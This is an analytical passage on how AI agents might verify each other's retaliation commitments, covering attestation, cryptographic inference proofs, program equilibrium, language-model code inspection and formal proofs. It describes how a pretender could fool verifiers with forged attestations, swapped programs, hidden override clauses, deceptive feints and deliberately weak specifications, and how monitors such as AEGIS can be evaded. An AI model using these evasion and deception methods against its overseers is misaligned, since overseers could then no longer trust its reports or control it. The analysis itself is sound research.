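The verifier gets 10 when every claim is fake and averages 0 when most are genuine, so it is tempted to refuse all evidence in advance. But this refusal is itself a commitment, with the same credibility problem as the threat to retaliate. If half of the claimants turn out to be genuine, the verifier gets 0 by holding back, −15 by attacking without checking and 4 by checking. It therefore has an incentive to check in secret, and a claimant that expects this may install the disposition after all.

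Schelling saw that a target can sometimes protect itself from threats in general in a related way, by being impossible to reach, since a threat must reach its target to influence it. A kidnapper who cannot contact the family cannot demand a ransom. A target can avoid proof more easily than the threat itself, because hearing a threat takes a moment, while verifying one may require the target's time, computing power and consent.

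Leskelä concludes from this that AI agents will find it much easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. Both parties to a trade want the other's promise verified and will share the work of verification, while the target of extortion has no interest in verifying the threat. She notes that human institutions show the same bias, since a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages.

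A refusal still has to come before the threat is installed. Suppose an extortionist demands 5 and, if its threat is real, will inflict a loss of 40 on a target that refuses. A target that thinks the threat is equally likely to be real or fake loses 5 by paying and 20 on average by refusing. If it spends 1 on a check and pays only when the threat is real, it loses 3.5 on average. So once the threat may already be in place, even a target of extortion does better to check.

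Purely defensive retaliation faces less of this resistance. An agent planning an attack wants to know whether its target will retaliate, and in the checking game, checking is worthwhile for it whenever it puts the chance that the claimant is genuine between 2.5% and 90%. It gains from a check only by finding pretenders to attack or by avoiding a loss of 40, but the check still gives a genuine defender the inspection it needs. An agent with no interest in attacking has no such reason to check, but the defender doesn't need to deter it.

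A known refusal to check also achieves less against a defender than against an extortionist. An extortionist chooses its victims and can tailor a threat to each, so it may pass over a target known to ignore proof. A defender often doesn't know who will attack, so it may install one disposition that applies to everyone. If other verifiers check often enough to keep 90% of claimants genuine, a verifier that refuses to check still faces a 90% chance that the claimant is genuine. Attacking without checking would yield −35 on average, so it holds back and gains nothing by refusing. Refusal works against a defender mainly when the verifier is the only potential attacker, because the defender then has no one else to deter by installing the disposition.

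Leskelä's argument therefore separates defence from extortion as well as cooperation from threats, with an exception for simple automatic devices, which extortionists can use as well as defenders can. She suggests that when many agents share a verification system, they could bar its use for extortion. Whoever ran the system would have to check what triggers each disposition to avoid certifying extortion as self-defence.

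## Establishing that the inspected program is the one running

An inspection is worthless if the claimant hands over one program and runs another. Clifton and his co-authors suggested that advanced AI systems could copy themselves and let their counterparts study the copies until they understood what commitments were in place. A reader asked how anyone would know that a copy was genuine. One of the authors replied that the question was important and that, as far as they knew, no paper on open-source game theory, the study of agents that can read each other's code, had addressed it. They had assumed that advanced systems might solve the problem in ways nobody can foresee, but conceded that such systems might equally find unforeseen ways to deceive each other.

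A claimant can easily mimic the disposition by writing a second program with a flawless rule for retaliation, giving it to the verifier and continuing to run the first. The verifier can't detect this by reading the second program, however carefully, because that program has no flaws. Access to the claimant's computer doesn't prove which program is running either, since the computer may only be passing messages to an agent somewhere else. Giving access also puts the claimant at risk, because the verifier may be an attacker.

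The claimant's own records have a similar weakness. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that the software under suspicion writes every entry in the signed logs of an agent's actions. A signature identifies the key used, but a substituted program could be using that key. The verifier needs evidence from something the claimant doesn't control, and the usual candidate is the processor.

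### How remote attestation works

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs there. Phones use them to guard cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent out servers that have them. In *remote attestation*, the hardware produces a signed report of the software loaded into the protected area, so that someone elsewhere can check it.

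The verifier inspects the program and its weights and computes their *hash*, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anything in the files changed. When the claimant loads its program, the processor also computes a hash, called the *measurement*. The verifier then sends a *nonce*, a random number it has never used before. The processor puts the nonce and the measurement into a report and signs it with a key that should never leave the hardware. The verifier checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates from the signing key back to the manufacturer, and compares the measurement with its own hash.

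| Step | What it shows | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh nonce | The claimant isn't reusing an old report | Its own random numbers |
| Measurement | Which files the processor loaded | The chip's design and the low-level software that does the measuring |
| Signature | Nobody has altered the report | That the key has stayed secret |
| Certificate chain | The key belongs to genuine hardware | The manufacturer |
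| Comparison | The loaded files match the inspected ones | Its own copy of the files and its own hash |

Sokolov tested a small version of this protocol on a software emulator of a security chip. A genuine report with a fresh nonce passed. After Sokolov replaced the model's stand-in, the signature remained valid but the measurement no longer matched. An old report failed against a new nonce, and so did a forged record of the agent's action attached to a valid report. An emulated chip provides no hardware protection, so the experiment supports only the logic of the protocol.

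For an agent with a learned policy, the measurement has to cover the weights. Sokolov notes that not all deployments measure them today. If the processor measures only the program, and the program reads its weights from a disk, the claimant can change the weights without changing the measurement. One remedy is to write the hash of the correct weights into the program and have it start only if the loaded weights match, so that the program's measurement covers the weights too.

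The verifier also has to know what the measured files do, including the firmware that starts the machine before the claimant's program runs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google publishes the firmware for its protected cloud machines and signs the measurements, but doesn't publish the source code. A customer can confirm that the machine started with Google's firmware, but would have to reverse-engineer that firmware to learn what it does.

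At every step but the first and last, the verifier relies on a company that makes or runs the hardware. Sokolov concludes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". Relying on such a company may be acceptable when two firms use chips from a third, but it is less so when the claimant acts for a government that has power over the manufacturer.

### From a loaded program to a retaliating agent

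If every check passes, the verifier knows that a certain program started on a certain kind of chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for AI systems that help score grant applications, and warns that it certifies only that the right model processed the right input, not that the model made a good decision. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) adds that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee its behavior.

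*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that comes close to what a claimant would need. It lets developers show users that an agent runs behind a guardrail, a program that screens requests and replies, without publishing the agent. A public wrapper program containing the guardrail runs in the protected area, and all of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through it. After the hardware measures the wrapper, the wrapper loads the developer's private agent as secret data. Each proof combines the wrapper's measurement with a hash of the request and the reply, so a user can confirm that the guardrail handled that reply without learning how the agent works.

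Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed report in 100 and the agent's reply in 100, and the user's check caught every change. Running in the protected area made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. A report took about 100 milliseconds to produce and about 5 milliseconds to check. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, mainly because the protected area must hold the whole system in memory.

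A claimant could borrow this design by putting its retaliation rule in a public wrapper around a private agent. The verifier would have to inspect only the wrapper, so the claimant would not have to reveal weaknesses elsewhere in its code. That would remove one reason an honest claimant might refuse inspection.

The design's limits also apply here. A guardrail can run exactly as promised and still fail. In the tests, one that screened for unsafe content caught only 54% of it. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also study it for ways to get past it, so Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. Similarly, a private agent that would rather not retaliate could learn what the wrapper counts as an attack and pass on only reports in which no attack appears.

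The private agent might also find a flaw in the wrapper and take control of it. Jin and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by allowing the private part to contain only text prompts and no executable code. In their tests, the language model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service. The measurement covered the wrapper's instructions for calling that service but not the weights that produced the answers. If a claimant's decision to retaliate depended on a learned policy, the same arrangement would not measure that policy, which is the most important part to verify.

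Retaliation raises a further problem because the operator can prevent it by switching off the machine. Guardrails don't have this problem, since they only need to stop certain outputs, and no unscreened reply gets out when the machine is off. The operator also controls the network connections to and from the protected area, and can block incoming news of an attack or the outgoing order to strike. The robots in the Effective Altruism Foundation's example, which share their programs but act by pressing a button, have the same weakness.

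The claimant could build a weapon that fires only on orders signed by the attested program. This prevents other software from firing the weapon, but doesn't prevent anyone from unplugging it. The verifier therefore still needs evidence about the sensors, the weapon and the connections between them, which attestation of the program doesn't provide.

### Attesting what an agent does

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation from an agent's code to its actions. Its system, AEGIS, is meant for scientific supercomputers, where an agent with valid permissions may read a data file containing hidden instructions from an attacker. Each agent gets a profile of permitted behaviour, such as the files it may open and the servers it may contact. A monitor on each machine records what the agent does and signs a bundle of evidence every second. A separate program compares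 the evidence with the profile and can slow down, suspend or end the agent's work.

In tests on a real machine, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in each of three trials, about half a second after the attack began. In a separate controlled study, it raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions. Its behaviour checks caught three of the four attacks in that study, but it needed a list of known attack patterns to catch the fourth. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, because any action the profile doesn't rule out is not a violation. They also assume that the defender runs the computer cluster. With a retaliation claim, the claimant usually runs the machine and could interfere with the monitor.

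Even a tamper-proof monitor would provide little evidence about whether an agent would retaliate. Monitoring works well for a prohibition, such as never contacting a certain server, because the agent either obeys or breaks it at every moment. A promise to retaliate requires nothing until someone attacks, so an agent that has the disposition and one that only claims to could produce identical records for years. The records would be more useful for checking prohibitions that protect the disposition, such as never writing to the file containing the retaliation rule.

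### When the claimant owns the machine

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 finding that someone with physical access to a current, fully updated server can cheaply forge attestations that pass as genuine. Intel replied, in a notice also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the underlying weakness in existing processors with an update.

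The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents a protected machine from a cloud company. The customer relies on the company to guard the building and on the chip to keep out other software. But a claimant with its own server has physical access and a motive to forge, and the manufacturers don't promise protection in that case.

How much passing attestation matters depends on how many pretenders would forge a pass. Using the other figures from the earlier table of four conditions, a verifier with a threshold of 0.2 should hold back once it is more than 31% sure that the inspected program is in control. Suppose that 10% of claimants run the program they hand over, and that all of them pass. After seeing a pass, the verifier should be 36% sure that the inspected program is in control if 20% of the other claimants forge one, but only 11% sure if 90% do.

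A check's low cost doesn't make up for this. By Fearon's formula, a check that costs a tenth as much as a perfect one but misses 90% of impostors leaves the same share of claims fake.

In the forum post, Ritual's employee argues that attestation also needs a statement of who holds the machine and whether it is safe from tampering. Without one, an attestation from a machine in a guarded data centre may look the same as one from the same type of machine in a basement. Amazon's and Microsoft's attestations carry the company's own signature, but according to the post, Google's standard ones did not. Intel has published a way for any hosting company to sign for the chips it controls, though the tools were not ready when the post appeared. In a separate project, Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls particular hardware. Chuang and colleagues say that operators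 of such systems have been moving towards location checks and lists of approved processors.

To convince verifiers, a claimant might place its retaliating program in a data centre that neither side controls. The verifier would then have to trust the host's staff and the government that can give them orders. The claimant would have to trust them too, because the host could switch the program off just before an attack. The claimant might also lose some secrecy. Researchers say that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from protected machines, though Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds that careful programming inside the protected area can mitigate the problem.

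Using several hosts reduces some of these risks and increases others. According to the forum post, if several hosts run the same program, a single honest one can expose a false output, but each host that holds a secret is another that could leak it. If any one host could order a retaliatory strike, the program would be harder to silence, but a single faulty or dishonest host could start a conflict.

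### Cryptographic proofs of what a model computed

Cryptography offers a way to check a computation without trusting the hardware it ran on. The claimant first publishes a *commitment* to its weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later without detection. When the model produces an output, the claimant adds a proof that

output = F(weights, input, random seed),

where F is the exact calculation that the model performs. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment. It doesn't have to repeat the calculation, and with *zero-knowledge* proofs it learns nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement.

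*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main components of such proofs. Much of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the resulting matrix is a long sum. A method called *sumcheck* lets the verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

The numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. If 3 and 5 form row 0 and 2 and 7 form row 1, the row totals are 8 and 9. Continuing each column in a straight line gives further rows, and the total of row X is 8 + X. Row 5, for example, contains −2 and 15, which add up to 13.

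Now suppose a dishonest claimant says that the four numbers add up to 20. The verifier asks for the formula for the row totals. Under the true formula, rows 0 and 1 would add up to 17, so the claimant might send 8 + 4X, which gives 8 and 12. The verifier picks a row at random, say row 5. The false formula gives 28, but the row adds up to 13. The claimant now has to defend another false sum, over two numbers instead of four. Each round halves the number of terms until one number is left, which the verifier can check against the claimant's commitments.

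The claimant escapes detection only if the verifier picks a row where the true and false formulas agree, which here is row 0. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws these random choices from about 2^124 possibilities, so escaping by chance is extremely unlikely. For steps that are not sums of products, such systems use tables of permitted inputs and outputs, and prove that each step's input and output appear as a pair in the table.

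Until recently, proofs for large models were very slow to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. For a model with 13 billion, it repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof of about 13 minutes for every token. Xia and colleagues note that the 13-minute proof covers a pass over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token, and that newer systems prove a whole reply at once. Even so, in April 2026 Bicakci described such proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

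By November, Solberg could prove in 92.5 seconds on one GPU that 4,096 tokens came from a 32-billion-parameter model. That is about 0.023 seconds per token, at a total cost of 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and one CPU core checks the proof in 19 seconds. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and handles a 400-billion-parameter model, although by default each proof covers only one token of a reply.

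Proofs are now practical enough for a verifier to demand them during an inspection, but the model in the proof may differ slightly from the one the claimant normally runs. Ordinary AI hardware rounds numbers in ways that vary from run to run, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Its most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions in a test text. A claimant that uses this kind of proof must therefore put the whole-number version in charge of retaliation. Otherwise, the proof will be about a similar model rather than the one that decides whether to retaliate. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a system that avoids the substitution by proving replies from models as companies normally serve them, while keeping the weights secret.

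Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and a claimant with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs. Yet proofs are most useful when the weights are secret, because a verifier that has the weights can often run the model itself and compare the answers, allowing for small rounding differences. When the weights are secret, proofs establish that the same hidden model produced every answer, but the verifier still has to find out what that model would do if attacked.

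A claimant might also want to prove how it acquired the disposition. Xia and colleagues cover systems that prove each step of *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as running it. Such a proof could show that the claimant trained on examples of retaliation, but not that the training had the intended effect.

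None of these proofs identifies the program that controls the weapon. A claimant could run the committed model on a rented computer only to answer the verifier's questions, while a different program controls the weapon. Attestation ties a program to a piece of hardware, which the verifier may be able to trace to the weapon. The verifier could use attestation to identify the machine and proofs to guard against forged outputs from it.

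A proof also covers only computations that have already run. The verifier can describe an attack to the committed model and demand a proof of its response, which stops the claimant from swapping in a more warlike model for the test. But the verifier cannot get a proof of the response to a real attack until it has attacked, which is too late to inform its decision about whether to attack.

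## Reading source code for the retaliation rule and its exceptions

If attestation has established which program controls the claimant, and the program consists of readable instructions, the verifier can look for the retaliation rule and for anything that might stop it from working.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program, which receives the source code of the other player's program and then chooses an action for its player. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

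A standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects, so if both players submit it, both cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, because two agents that follow the same strategy defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

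In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) present a program that searches for proofs instead of comparing texts. The program, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), checks every possible proof up to a set length and cooperates only if one shows that the opponent will cooperate with it.

A verifier in the example game could submit a similar program that attacks unless it finds a proof that the claimant's program strikes when attacked. The claimant's best reply is a program that provably does so, because it then gets 0 instead of −20. The verifier can't gain by switching to an unconditional attack, which would now give it −40. The threat is credible because the claimant has no further choice after submitting its program.

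For this solution, Critch and colleagues assume that each agent receives a valid copy of the other's code and that the proof checker never accepts a false proof. The running time of their simple search method grows exponentially with proof length, although they expect better methods to be much faster. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls full transparency "a strong descriptive assumption", since real agents may know little more about each other than which company built them. In its experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs that could learn more about each other sustained more cooperation.

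A claimant must also write code that others can analyse. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC gives no reward to an opponent made of "spaghetti code", however cooperative it is. Whether a verifier should be as strict depends on its threshold, the probability of retaliation above which it holds back. If 30% of the programs it cannot analyse would retaliate, a verifier with a threshold of 0.2 should hold back unless it finds proof that the program won't retaliate, while one with a threshold of 0.8 should attack unless it finds proof that the program will.

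Even a program of a few lines can mislead a careful reader. When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both programs find a proof and cooperate, provided the permitted proofs are long enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Yet when Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% guessed that both searches would end without a proof and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DUPOC meets its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds proof of defection. Duclaux and colleagues settled that case four years later. An inspector should therefore be wary of a rule that makes retaliation depend on what the claimant can prove about the verifier, because such a rule is harder to follow than one that responds to an event.

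### A ten-line example

The Python-style program below is meant to retaliate. The agent runs `respond` on every event its sensors report.

```
 1  def is_attack(event, settings):
 2      return event.source != "unknown" and event.damage >= settings["minimum"]
 3  def respond(event):
 4      settings = load("settings.txt")
 5      if is_attack(event, settings):
 6          deadline = event.time + 60
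 7          while now() < deadline:
 8              if confirmed(event):
 9                  strike(event.source)
10                  return
```

Suppose the sensors report damage of 500 from the verifier at noon, and the settings file sets the minimum at 100. Line 5 classifies the event as an attack. The program then waits for confirmation until 60 seconds after noon, and strikes if it comes. There are at least four places where an exception could be, so a quick reading isn't enough to conclude that the agent retaliates against any serious attack.

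The *definition of attack* in line 2 leaves out damage from an unknown source. This is reasonable, because a strike needs a target, but a verifier able to hide its identity can then attack without triggering retaliation. The minimum also applies to each event separately, so ten attacks that each do 99 damage never reach it. An inspector should list the attacks the verifier could really make and check each one against the definition.

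Lines 8 and 9 call functions whose instructions are elsewhere. `confirmed` might return "false" whenever the expected loss from a conflict exceeds a certain figure, which would make it an override clause. `strike` might only write a line in a log. The functions' names are not evidence of what they do, so the inspector has to read them, then the functions they call, and so on down to the instruction that sends the order to the weapon.

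Line 4 uses *outside data*. After the inspection, the claimant could raise the minimum in the settings file to a billion without changing the program, and an attestation that measured only the program would still match. The inspector has to find out who can write to every file, database or server that the program consults. It could also ask the claimant to put the numbers in the program.

The *time limit* in line 6 runs from the moment of the event. If damage reports take two minutes to arrive, the deadline has already passed when the program reaches line 7, and the program never strikes. An attacker that can block confirmation for a minute also avoids retaliation. The inspector also has to check the clock, because `now()` returns whatever time the machine is set to.

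None of these features shows bad faith. The deadline keeps the agent from striking on old information, and confirmation prevents false alarms, which make a threat less effective. An honest claimant could still remove much of the doubt by writing the numbers directly into the program, counting time from the arrival of the report, and handing over the text of every function. Refusing such easy changes gives the verifier some reason for suspicion.

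### Language models as inspectors

Real programs are much longer than ten lines, so a verifier would probably use AI to read them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how well language models predict what a strategic program will do. It used 239 human-written programs for playing repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model read a program and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction.

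The models received three versions of each program, all without comments. The second version also had uninformative class names, and the third, an obfuscated version, had a meaningless string in place of every name in the code.

| Model | Original names | Class names masked | All names obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
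| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |

The small drop in the last column suggests that the models were following the logic of the code and not just guessing from names. They did worse on programs that make random choices.

An inspector with 84% accuracy could be useful. If it were equally likely to misjudge genuine claimants and pretenders, it would pass 84% of the genuine claimants and 16% of the pretenders, a ratio of about 5. That ratio is enough to deter a verifier with a threshold of 0.2 in the earlier example, where one claimant in ten was genuine, but far too low to deter one with a threshold of 0.8.

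The test was easier than a real inspection in some respects, because the obfuscation left the structure of each program intact and nobody had written the programs to deceive a reader. The models also had to predict behaviour towards a friendly opponent, which reveals little about the response to an attack. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but a pretender can use the same models to write fakes and check which ones pass inspection.

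Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs for repeated games. In each of ten rounds, the model could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own. They told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. GPT-4o then checked the programs for certain features. Only the deceptive agents often used feints, code written mainly to mislead the opponent, and they did not substantially outscore their opponents.

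That result is only mildly reassuring for a verifier. The programs played repeated games, so a deceived opponent could respond in the next round, but a verifier that misreads a retaliation rule may lose 40 before it gets another chance. GPT-4o also had help in finding the feints, because it could read each agent's plain-language description of its strategy, while the opponents saw only the code.

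### Why no inspector can decide every case

A better inspector would make fewer mistakes, but even the best inspector faces a mathematical limit. In 1953 the logician Henry Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Retaliating whenever attacked is one of these properties.

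The proof for retaliation is short. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program with two instructions for what to do when attacked:

1. Run P on x, with no access to the weapon.
2. Strike.

The new program reaches the second instruction and retaliates if, and only if, P eventually stops. So a procedure that could always determine whether the new program retaliates could also always determine whether P stops on x. This is the *halting problem*, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves it for every program. If one did, someone could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and then did the opposite of the procedure's prediction.

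If the rule sets a deadline of 60 seconds for the strike, the verifier can check the program's response to one particular event by running it for that long. But if the description of an event takes up 100 bytes, there are 2^800 possible events, far too many to try. The verifier would have to reason about all of them together, and a pretender can make that reasoning as hard as it likes. For example, it could make the strike wait for a search that finishes in time only if some unproved mathematical conjecture is false.

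*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites Rice's theorem as one reason program equilibrium has stayed mostly theoretical, and proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of code. These models can be wrong, as the accuracy figures above show. Certainty is still possible for the programs that matter most, because the theorem only rules out a procedure that gives a correct answer for *every* program. A procedure can answer "proved" for some programs and "don't know" for the rest without ever being wrong.

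### Making the claimant supply the proof

A genuine claimant wants the verifier to reach the right answer, so it has no reason to write a program that is hard to analyse. It can use a language in which every program halts, and supply a proof that the program retaliates, which the verifier then only has to check. Most programs that remain undecided belong to owners that cannot or will not help. Some of these owners are pretenders, but others may be genuine claimants that are hiding a weakness or run on neural network weights.

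George Necula and Peter Lee developed this arrangement in the 1990s under the name *proof-carrying code*, for computers that run software from strangers. The recipient publishes a rule, and the supplier sends the software with a formal proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient's computer works out from the software what must be true for it to obey the rule, then checks step by step that the proof establishes this. Checking a proof is mechanical, though finding one may take a huge effort. If the supplier changes the software afterwards, either the check fails or the changed software still obeys the rule.

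The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier or the AI that found the proof. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) observes that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) recommends a checker of only a few thousand lines, which people can audit completely, with independent versions in other languages as a cross-check.

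For the ten-line program, the claimant would have to prove a statement such as:

*For every event e, if Attack(e) is true, then `respond(e)` orders a strike on the source of e within 60 seconds.*

Suppose the verifier defines Attack(e) as damage of at least 100 from any source. The claimant cannot prove the statement, because the program does nothing when the source is unknown. A proof would also require knowing what the settings file contains, whether `confirmed` will return "true" and how late the report will arrive. The claimant must either fix the program or add conditions to the statement, such as "if the minimum is 100 and confirmation arrives in time". Either change exposes the hidden exceptions, and the verifier can then study a statement of a few lines instead of a program that may have thousands.

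If the claimant keeps the rule in a public wrapper, like Jin and colleagues' guardrail, the proof only has to cover the wrapper and its isolation from the private agent.

### How quickly proof has become practical

Until recently, most honest claimants would have had a good reason not to offer a proof, because writing one took so much work. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the engineers behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on the proof as on design and programming.

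*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could take over this work by giving them formal specifications and asking for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language where automatic tools handle much of the proof, and on 27% in Lean, where the models usually had to write more of it themselves. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

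By 2026, AI was proving properties of software in everyday use. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, February 2026) describes a proof of about 7,800 lines that Claude wrote in about 96 hours under human guidance. A closely related proof had taken experts several months. In July, ImperialViolet reported that several models could prove detailed properties of part of a decompression program in about 20 minutes.

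Larger projects followed in the autumn, when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes and similar errors only at 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a modelled computing environment.

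In the paper *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved that the software behind the messaging app Signal provides key security guarantees of its protocol. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. A retaliation rule should need a much shorter specification than an encryption protocol does.

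These results make a claimant's refusal to provide a proof more informative. When a proof took years of expert work, not having one was only weak evidence of pretending. If an AI system can now produce one in hours or days, a claimant with a short, readable rule and no proof looks more like a pretender. Easier checking also reduces the share of pretenders that can survive, as in the game with costly checks.

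### Proving the wrong statement

A checker can prove that a program meets its specification even when the specification requires very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny. On one set of coding problems, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% did not state what the result should be, and only 1.9% referred to a separately written specification. The verifier had checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but usually not whether its answer would be right.

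The 1.9% figure overstates the problem somewhat, because a program can state a meaningful requirement without referring to a separate specification. The method also never asked the model for such requirements, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report success, not the method. But even in their own stricter system, which required every program to refer to its specification, 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

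A retaliation claim could go wrong in the same way. Compare two statements:

- Whenever the program strikes, an attack has occurred.
- Whenever an attack occurs, the program strikes.

The first rules out unprovoked strikes, so a program that never strikes satisfies it. Only the second requires retaliation. A claimant who had proved only the first could truthfully advertise "a machine-checked proof linking every strike to an attack".

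*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found that writing the right specification is now harder for AI than meeting it. Claude Opus 4.8 was tested on 500 real software problems. It solved 85% of them unaided and 95% when given a correct formal specification. It did no better than unaided when it had to write its own specification, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. These were honest mistakes, but an agent pretending to have installed a retaliation rule could leave the same kind of gap on purpose.

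The verifier is safest writing the specification itself, as the recipient does in proof-carrying code. If the claimant writes it, the verifier can test it as Ma and colleagues tested theirs, by trying it on programs known to be wrong. The verifier would write several programs that fail to retaliate, such as one that ignores anonymous attacks and one that only writes to a log. If any of them satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak.

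The checker may also have flaws. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a false statement. A pretender has good reason to look for another. Running the proof through several independently written checkers would make such a bug much harder to exploit, since they would all have to accept the same false proof.

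### From the program to the world

Even a correct proof of the right statement covers only the records that the program receives. In the example, Attack(e) depends on a number called `event.damage`, and someone has to decide how that number relates to real damage. If the verifier copies the claimant's secrets without breaking anything, `event.damage` might be 0. More generally, Ma and colleagues state that nobody can formally guarantee that a specification matches what people meant by it.

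This gap puts the claimant at risk as well as the verifier. A verifier that notices an attack missing from the definition can keep quiet and carry out that attack. If the claimant widens the definition to be safe, it may retaliate over an accident or an ordinary dispute. The claimant also can't easily ask the verifier for help, because a verifier that insists on including a certain attack may reveal that it has considered making it.

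The sensors are a further weak point. A claimant could hide an override clause in a sensor by building it never to report damage above a certain figure, and every proof about the program would remain valid. An attacker could also blind the sensors before striking. Sensors can sign their readings to guard against tampering on the way to the program, but a signed reading can still be false. The verifier has to inspect the sensors as closely as the code, and may want several kinds of sensor controlled by different parties.

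Errors also tend to lie at the edge of what has been proved, where outside data enters the program. De Moura describes how Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that Claude tried to break the program with about 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the Lean application code. But a 156-byte file could crash the program, because an unverified part used the size given in the file's header without checking it. A second file of the same size exposed a flaw in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses.

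If an attacker can send a message that crashes the agent before it evaluates the attack, the retaliation rule never runs, even if the claimant has proved the rule. The claimant should therefore also prove that no input can stop the program. Such a flaw is less dangerous to the verifier, because it makes retaliation less likely. But a verifier that doesn't know about the flaw may hold back when it could have attacked safely.

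### Whether the compiler kept the meaning

Processors run machine code, which a program called a *compiler* produces from the source code that people read. In a lecture published in 1984, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how a rigged compiler can add behavior that no reading of the source would reveal.

Thompson's attack had three steps. He first changed a compiler so that it added a secret password of his own whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords on Unix, an operating system. Anyone reading the compiler's source could have spotted this, so he made a second change, which had the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. Finally, he removed both changes from the source. Each new compiler built from the clean source still contained them, because an altered compiler had produced it.

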